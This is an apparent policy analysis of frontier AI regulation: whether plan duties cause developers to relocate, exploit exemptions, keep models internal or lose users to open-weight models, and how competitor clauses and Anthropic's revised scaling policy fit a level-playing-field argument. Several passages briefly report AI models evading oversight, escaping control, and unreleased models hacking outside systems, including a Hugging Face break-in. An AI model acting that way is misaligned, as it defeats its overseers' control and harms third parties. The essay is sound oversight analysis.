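Suppose complying fully with the Act costs a developer €10 million a year. An American company with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so it should comply even if it sees only a 2% chance of that fine. A Chinese company with €500 million in turnover faces at most €15 million, so the chance of a fine would have to exceed two-thirds to justify complying. The Commission might also struggle to collect the money if the company had no assets in Europe. It could threaten to block the model instead, but a company that earned only €3 million a year in Europe would lose less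 by leaving than by complying.

Only some developers would then comply with a duty that legally applies to all of them, and those that did would lose business to the rest just as if the rest were legally exempt.

The first requests for information may have begun to address this. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If it applied those criteria equally, several Chinese companies should have received requests. But the Commission did not name the recipients, and the only two named in later reports, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. If the AI Office published which companies it had questioned and which had replied, competitors could judge whether it treats everyone alike.

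## AI developers outside the rules: relocation, exemptions, internal use and open-weight models

Besides delaying or withholding a release in Europe, there are four ways frontier AI activity could fall outside a plan duty. A developer could move to another jurisdiction, lose business to a rival too small for the law to cover, or keep its best model for its own staff. Customers could also switch to an open-weight model from China, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These shifts count as leakage only if the duty makes them more common.

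### What ties a developer to the United States

A developer that wants to leave the United States has to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop all of these except the staff from leaving, without asking Congress. Moving AI chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so export controls apply. An emergency powers law also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. According to the essay, this law would probably cover the transfer of a model's trained parameters.

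A frontier developer could hardly leave the United States in secret, because it would have to move millions of chips, and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. It could abandon its American chips and start again elsewhere, but the main suppliers of data centres, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. According to The Recursive, a technology news site, the country has roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing. Chip manufacturers also depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company.

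This legal and political forecast could be wrong. A court might decide that an American company's wish to leave is not a foreign threat. A company might also avoid a confrontation by gradually putting its new teams and data centres abroad, although Redwood Research expects the government to resist that too. The argument is weaker for founders who have not yet built anything in the United States, since they have less to leave behind.

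If the argument is right, a federal plan duty would cause little relocation, because the government that imposed it could also stop companies from leaving. Legislators could then discount threats to leave, which Redwood Research says AI companies have used before to try to prevent regulation.

### Leaving California

A company can still move to another state. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, predicted that it would drive people out of the state. OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its head office.

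Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody could test the prediction. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is a poor test of it because the law is less demanding. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. SB 53 does neither, so companies that stay under it might still have left under SB 1047.

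New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, bringing the total to three by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and CSIS notes that it requires outside evaluation, which is optional in California. A developer that moved from California to Illinois to avoid regulation would therefore face a stricter evaluation requirement.

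Where a company is based matters little under these laws. California's definition of a covered developer, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention location. New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Californian company could avoid it only by keeping its models out of New York, and so losing its customers there.

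In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) object that bills in California and New York would impose costs well beyond those states' borders, and suggest that this may be unconstitutional. A developer gains little by moving to another state if the laws do reach that far, but moving would become worthwhile if a court confined each law to companies inside the state.

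An AI developer's departure from California would be weak evidence of leakage. The developer would probably still have to follow SB 53, and it might have left because of taxes or rents.

### An invitation from Austria

The best-known relocation proposal of 2026 would have moved a developer to a place with stricter rules. After the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, Austria wrote to Virkkunen urging the EU to consider hosting the company, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). In Europe, Anthropic would still have been subject to the AI Act, which CSIS considers broader than any US state law in the models, risks and harms it covers.

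The letter shows what Austria wanted but doesn't show whether Anthropic was interested. The Recursive reports that the United States lifted the restrictions within weeks, which removed part of the motive. It also argues that a company with a European head office would still depend on American chips and cloud providers, so the US government would keep much of its leverage.

Even so, the episode shows that government actions other than a plan duty might also influence where a developer settles. An unpredictable export ban can cut a company off from its foreign customers overnight, whereas a safety framework requires some staff time and testing. A country with a plan duty and stable rules may be more attractive to developers than one with neither.

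### Which developers fall below the thresholds

Most laws on frontier AI use computing power, money or both to decide whom they cover. The table shows the thresholds for the strictest duties in five laws and bills, mostly as CSIS describes them.

| Law or bill | Status | Computing operations used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | No threshold |
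| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Proposed | No threshold | More than $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in a year |

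New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register with a new state office. In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

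A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold is only partly exempt in either state. It does not need a safety framework, but it must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

It is hard to say which developers are exempt. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but said no existing model had passed 10^26 operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who thought a few already had. CSIS concluded that the law covered only xAI and OpenAI, based on a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI that listed two such models from xAI and one from OpenAI.

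That count probably misses some models, because developers do not have to publish how much computing they used, even in the reports that SB 53 requires. If it were complete, Anthropic and Google would have no duty to write a framework, but press reports on the New York law name Anthropic among the companies that must register. New York will publish a list of registered developers, so from 2027 outsiders will at least see which companies accept that the law applies to them.

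The revenue threshold can exempt a developer with enormous computing power. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they planned to sell nothing until they had built an AI far more capable than people. A company that follows this plan has no revenue, so neither state would require it to write a framework.

Fast-growing companies are temporarily exempt because the laws base coverage on revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 would not need a framework until 2028.

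### How the exemptions grew

Lawmakers had considered ways to cover smaller developers but dropped most of them. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, an early version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. The legislature removed that clause in 2024 under political pressure. Newsom then criticised the bill in his veto message for missing smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

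The legislature narrowed SB 53 too. California Compute's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) reproduces a committee analysis that lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones, a provision that CSIS links to concern about the Chinese company DeepSeek. That provision was also dropped.

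Brookings mentions a worry that companies will stay just below the computing threshold or split up to stay below the revenue threshold. The laws make both difficult because they add up the revenue of companies under common control and count computing used for later training as well as for the original run. A developer that limited its computing would also risk falling behind competitors that did not. The duty gives developers little reason to sacrifice performance, since the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework.

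Few customers are likely to move to exempt firms, because the costs of the duties are mostly fixed and should hardly affect prices. An exempt developer may still be dangerous, but if it would have built the same model without the law, the danger comes from a gap in the law's coverage rather than from leakage.

The gap could widen as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and the amount halves each year. By 2028 a developer would need only 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Growing budgets will also put more models above the threshold. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold might then cover many ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones.

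California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also do business where a law applies but never release its most powerful model. Both state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the public report on a new model's risks is due only when the developer releases the model.

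Both laws address internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from models its own staff use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found several weaknesses in these provisions. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines how much use is extensive. Employees might start by trying a model on a few programming tasks and end up relying on it for most of their research, without the company ever formally deciding to deploy it.

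Models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on internal code every day in February and connects it to other systems. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. The state eventually receives a summary without the test data officials would need to check it. Officials will be able to see from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have.

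The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act applies to models on the market, but Kwon and Casper cite a recital that counts a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include in-house use. On this reading, the Act covers most internal use within the EU. A developer whose staff used the model only in San Francisco might still be outside the Act, and regulators would see a general framework for an internal model rather than a detailed report on it.

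The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a larger gap for models kept inside a company. It would require developers to hand over code and training data on request, and would ban them from releasing a model if they didn't comply. The ban would not affect a model that was never released, and officials would have to know the model existed before they could ask about it.

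### Why developers keep models to themselves

Developers already use powerful models internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

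OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Events support that view, since unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026.

The motive Mills describes is fear of the models, not a wish to avoid regulation. A developer that kept a model internal for this reason would have done so without any law, so this would not be leakage. It might even be a sign of caution, as long as the developer secured the model properly.

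A duty that applies only on release could still lead developers to keep models for internal use in some cases. A required report that costs $5 million will not stop a developer from releasing a model that would bring in $1 billion. But suppose a law forbids release until the model meets a safety standard, which takes six months. During that time the developer can use the model to write code and design its successor, so its rivals may face stronger competition even though no customer has seen the model.

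Some insiders told Mills that companies could keep their best models internal and sell products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. Such sales would make it more profitable to keep a model internal. If a company sold only results, such as the design of a new material, it might argue that it had never made the model available to a third party. Lawmakers could close this loophole by requiring the detailed risk report once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not the developer releases it.

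### How close the Chinese open-weight models are

With open-weight models, the activity outside the rules includes use as well as development. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor these users or withdraw the model.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the best open-weight models about six months behind the best proprietary ones in June 2026. It also cited Stanford University's AI Index, in which the top closed model led the top open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a small gap there does not mean that an open model is nearly as good at breaking into computer systems. The unreleased models that Mills describes are far ahead of the public ones, so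 open models are probably more than six months behind the most advanced systems.

How far open-weight developers lag behind affects what a plan duty can achieve. Suppose an American developer has a new model ready but spends four months adding safeguards because of the law. If open-weight developers are six months behind, a model of similar ability without those safeguards appears two months after the safer one. If they are three months behind, it appears a month before. But some developers catch up through distillation, training their models on a released model's answers. They would have to wait for the release, so the duty could slow them down too.

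### What China requires

China regulates AI heavily, but with different aims. Brookings describes rules that require developers to register algorithms, moderate content and undergo security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. It calls this approach more prescriptive and centralised than California's. These rules may cost a developer as much as a safety framework would, so Chinese companies do not necessarily have lower regulatory costs overall. But requirements to register algorithms or filter political content do not oblige a developer to plan for the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon.

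Some Chinese organisations have made voluntary commitments about such risks. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models. But a research institute's framework does not bind commercial developers, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

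American state laws could in principle apply to Chinese developers, since the definitions do not depend on nationality. But none of the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 was Chinese. A large company such as Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so it would be exempt only if its models used less computing than the law's threshold. A smaller developer might fall below both thresholds. The EU can cover more models because its computing threshold is lower and it has the power to designate models. Its exemption for open-source models does not apply to those that pose systemic risk.

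Enforcement is harder when people can download a model. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but CEPS notes that people could still download the model itself, including from Hugging Face. CEPS recommends putting duties on such platforms, although copies would remain elsewhere. Most businesses would need a cloud provider or expensive chips to run a very large model, and European regulators can reach cloud providers more easily than individuals with a downloaded file.

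### Price, regulation and security of supply

The Italian case shows that a ban may not remove a model. Because the ban concerned DeepSeek itself, the case does not show that regulation makes people use open-weight models more. A plan duty would cause leakage only if it made customers leave regulated developers for open-weight alternatives.

Price is a simpler explanation for much of the switching. Suppose a European company pays an American developer $1 million a year and could run a Chinese open-weight model for $200,000. If a law requiring corporate plans raised the American price by 1%, the annual saving from switching would grow from $800,000 to $810,000. A company that switched after the law took effect would almost certainly have had reason to switch already.

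A rule could have a larger effect if it changed the product. If a safety framework led an American developer to block many legitimate chemistry questions, a laboratory might prefer an open model even at the same price. Criminals would have an even stronger reason to switch. Their switching matters most for safety, but it would barely change overall adoption figures because they are a tiny share of users.

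Researchers could separate these causes by comparing how much open-weight models' share of business use grew in the EU after a new duty took effect with how much it grew in a similar market without the duty. The comparison would work only if nothing else had changed in one market but not the other.

When the United States cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, European companies and governments learned that the US government could take away a service they relied on. An open-weight model that they run themselves does not carry that risk. A rise in European use of open-weight models after June could therefore reflect fear of American export controls, lower prices or the start of AI Act enforcement in August. Download counts alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

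### Which escape has the strongest evidence

The evidence is strongest for internal use. The text of the laws has gaps, developers already hold unreleased models, and some of those models have caused harm outside the company. However, the evidence suggests that developers held these models back because of safety fears and research needs, not to avoid a requirement to produce a plan.

Open-weight models rank second because they are close behind the best publicly available models, and a national ban did not stop people from downloading one. The evidence that plan duties increase their use is weaker, because price and security of supply would also increase it.

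Exempt firms rank third. The thresholds certainly leave out some developers, but nobody can reliably list them from public information, and complying with the current duties costs covered firms too little to shift much business to exempt ones.

Relocation has the weakest evidence, although opponents of regulation have often threatened it. That evidence rests on predictions about a bill that never became law. Export controls and dependence on American chips would make it very difficult for developers to leave the country, and those that moved to another state would usually still be subject to the duty.

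## Company statements and safety frameworks: do binding rules shield careful AI developers?

Even if a plan duty is unlikely to make AI developers leave, the question remains whether it helps the careful ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts placed competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or governments to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations took no new precautions. With "pragmatic mitigations", they put the chance at 10% or less. These figures are expert opinions about the danger, and they don't show that a legal duty would reduce the pressure to race.

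We can test the level-playing-field argument against what developers have said and done. If it is right, developers that want to be careful should ask for binding rules, and their voluntary plans should weaken when rivals don't adopt similar ones. Once a law requires plans from all the main competitors, developers should behave differently, for instance by giving up the right to relax safeguards when a rival relaxes its own.

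### Which developers asked for binding rules

Anthropic fits the first prediction best. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill became law, noting that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted practices similar to its own. It welcomed the bill because it would legally hold all covered models to this standard. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that when Anthropic published its compliance plan, it argued that companies could no longer quietly abandon their transparency commitments.

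This support is weak evidence of racing pressure, because Anthropic already did most of what the bill required. The law would require few changes from Anthropic and might require more from a less prepared rival. Anthropic makes a more demanding proposal in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It writes that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. An outsider could then reject Anthropic's own case for a release. This proposal goes further against the company's interests, although it places no burden on the company until a legislature acts on it.

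OpenAI mostly asked for uniform rules. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google had both sent submissions asking the federal government to override state laws through federal law or policy (pre-emption). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes those submissions. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

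Pre-emption can help a careful developer if Congress replaces the state laws with an equally strict national duty, because more competitors would then face the same rules. Pre-emption without a replacement can harm the developer by removing the common duty. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times* as too blunt, while Anthropic continued to call for a federal framework.

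Companies and their leaders did not always take the same position on AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor approved it in December 2025, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and set up a political committee in California to back candidates who favoured lighter AI rules. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Its founder, Elon Musk, had publicly backed SB 1047, the stricter California bill, in 2024. His support was more informative than an endorsement of SB 53, because SB 1047 would have required more of his company.

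Threats to leave were also a poor guide to what companies did. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU over its AI rules. OpenAI later signed the Code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most advanced models in the EU.

The first prediction therefore holds for some developers and some rules. The developers were most willing to accept duties that resembled their existing practice, but companies would be willing to do that whether or not they feared careless rivals.

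### What competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, examined the safety frameworks of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

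The clauses that let companies loosen their own restrictions became broader as more companies wrote frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause, but both companies added one in early 2025.

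The reasoning behind the clauses is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a developer that blocks them may achieve little. OpenAI and Anthropic gave versions of this reason. No company cited fear of losing business in its framework, although Williams and colleagues think it may also be a factor, since safeguards take time and money.

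The three leading developers now account for competitors in different ways. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the conditions the company set itself in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats competitors as one of several considerations in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals matter | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Anthropic argues that its models add little to risks other developers already create |
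| What the company may do | Adjust its own requirements | Judge the added risk of a release to be low, or accept security that matches other similar models | Continue developing or releasing its models |
| Conditions | Confirm that the risks have changed, admit the adjustment publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival | Weigh the comparison alongside the effectiveness of safeguards, the scale of the release and past incidents | Publish an analysis of competitors and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and the trust that helps oversee the company |

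OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, since it has to stay above the rival's level and tell the public. Anthropic's conditions give more people a chance to object. Google DeepMind's conditions leave it the most room for judgment. For misuse, it can compare both its release safeguards and its protection against theft with those of other models. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, its framework mentions this comparison only for protection against theft.

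Google DeepMind also makes the level-playing-field argument almost directly, writing that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### How comparisons with rivals can increase risk

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to know how capable a rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how much total risk would rise if the company relaxed its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably. Developers struggle to test even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, so outsiders will tend to underestimate how well a rival's model is protected.

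Small errors in judging a rival's safeguards can accumulate. Suppose developers A and B each block 99% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other blocks one percentage point less than it really does. A thinks B blocks 98%, so it relaxes its own safeguards until it blocks 98.5%, believing it is still the more protective of the two. B then thinks A blocks 97.5% and drops to 98%. After one more round, A blocks 97.5% and B blocks 97%. Although each tried to stay more protective than the other throughout, A now lets through two and a half times as many dangerous requests as at the start, and B three times as many.

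Even with perfect information, the reasoning works only for some dangers. It is most plausible for a determined criminal who can choose the weaker model, but it fails for accidents, which become more common as more people use a poorly protected product. Suppose two developers have 100 million users each, and good safeguards limit serious accidents, such as harmful medical advice, to one a year per million users. If one developer drops its safeguards and its accident rate triples, the yearly total rises from 200 to 400. If the other then does the same because its rival is already unsafe, the total rises to 600.

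Misuse can also grow when both models are poorly protected, because a criminal may combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues add that one defector could trigger several clauses at once, or companies could each accept small increases in risk that nobody notices until they add up. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also raises the concern that companies could collectively weaken their safeguards.

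A fixed baseline avoids part of the problem. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to judge whether it helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline in a similar definition. A rival's careless release in 2026 cannot change either baseline, but if a company has a competitor clause, the release can still affect what the company does after its own model crosses the threshold.

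The spread of these clauses fits the second prediction, but the clauses are only permissions, and none of the documents shows that a developer has used one to remove a safeguard.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

The clearest case of a voluntary plan weakening is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The revision removed the company's commitment, present in earlier versions, to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

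Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. But it lists security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model only among its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

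The company gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

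Anthropic's own explanation matches what the level-playing-field argument predicts, but the company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It acted on a forecast, not on the experience of pausing and losing ground. It had other reasons too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also describe how much work the existing protections had taken. A company that found its promises too burdensome could give the same public explanation as one that rivals had forced to retreat.

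The change was also smaller in practice than it looked. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. According to Williams and Freund, the difference is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax, and now starts from weaker ones that it might strengthen.

The policy sets out when Anthropic would strengthen its precautions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, it will delay that model as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable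 cost, Anthropic will try to match it but need not delay.

In an assurance game, a developer prefers to be careful as long as the others are, so matching every careful competitor is a sensible strategy. But it is hard to get strong evidence that all competitors are careful. Suppose there are five, all careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, independently of the others. Its chance of obtaining that evidence about all five is only 33%. A law that made developers disclose their precautions in a comparable form could raise that chance without requiring anyone to slow down.

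### The critics of the change

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later became more favourable. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that companies that had copied its earlier policy would weaken theirs too. However, they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it considers the risks of its models justified. But the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

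One of their criticisms bears on the argument for binding rules. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would solve it, and they found that it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had anticipated this criticism, saying that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

Other critics cared more about the broken promise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made the commitment appear more binding than it was.

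Anthropic's defence also has a weakness. A developer that races because of its rivals gives them a reason to race too. Its explanation may be sincere, but every competitor could give the same one, so it supports adopting a common rule rather than trusting any of them.

### What changed after the laws applied

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nearly two months after SB 53 took effect and six months after the EU's duties began. The level-playing-field argument gives no reason to expect these laws to prevent that, because they require covered developers to have plans but don't require a rival to pause when Anthropic does. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and described it as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

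The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". The timing suggests that the deadlines prompted at least some of the writing. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because a company can describe its existing practices in more detail without changing them.

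OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet both laws. The framework has no competitor clause, and in it OpenAI states that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework, for which it wrote its competitor clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

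Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model and OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards in response. If that would breach the legal plan, OpenAI has to rewrite the plan first, and it has committed to publishing any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. That gives regulators and competitors a chance to react. However, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide which risks are acceptable, so it may be able to relax a safeguard without changing the plan.

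Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents. It revised the voluntary policy four more times between April and July 2026. One revision let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews, and another reduced the number of staff who could see unredacted Risk Reports. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026 and kept the comparison with other companies' models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes a stronger security standard and new warning levels for less severe risks, but finds limited external accountability.

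Keeping two documents makes legal sense. Under SB 53, a developer risks a fine if it violates its own framework. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failure to publish or update the framework as another possible violation. A company that promises in its legal plan to pause under certain conditions could break the law by carrying on, but one that promises only to "consider" pausing probably would not. The law therefore gives developers a reason to hedge in the legal plan and put more ambitious promises in documents that nobody can enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most providers already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pauses.

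A law of this kind makes competitor clauses easier to find but does not remove them. It could still protect a careful developer from a rival that falsely claims to have safeguards, because the claim would be easier to punish, but not from a rival that openly reserves the right to do less.

European regulators could go further without new legislation. Williams and colleagues note that the EU Code appears to let companies compare their protection against theft with that of open models, but leaves it unclear whether they can use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards. If the AI Office refused to accept such comparisons, no developer under the Code could use them to justify weaker safeguards. Researchers could then check whether safeguards became more alike, which would be better evidence of changed conduct than a longer framework.

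### A common promise without legal force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tests what competitors do when they make the same promise and no law enforces it. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

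Companies that train and release frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control. They monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

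The accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text leaves open whether the measures could later become law.

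As in the earlier two-firm example, a company can gain by breaking such a promise while its rivals keep it, and the accord doesn't reduce that gain. The accord could still help in an assurance game, where each company prefers to keep its promise if the others do, but only if the companies learned whether the others were keeping theirs. The auditors report to each company's own board, so competitors may never see the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could become a way to share the audit findings.

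There is good reason to want more than a company's assurance. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Two months is too short to judge whether the promise will hold. The most useful evidence would be whether each signatory names its auditor, publishes the main findings and delays a release when the auditor objects. Gan's race model, which assumes that the accord does not limit development speed, suggests that delaying releases matters most.

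The accord also lacks the signatures of important competitors, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even if all six companies keep their promises, they will still face competition from developers that made no such promises.

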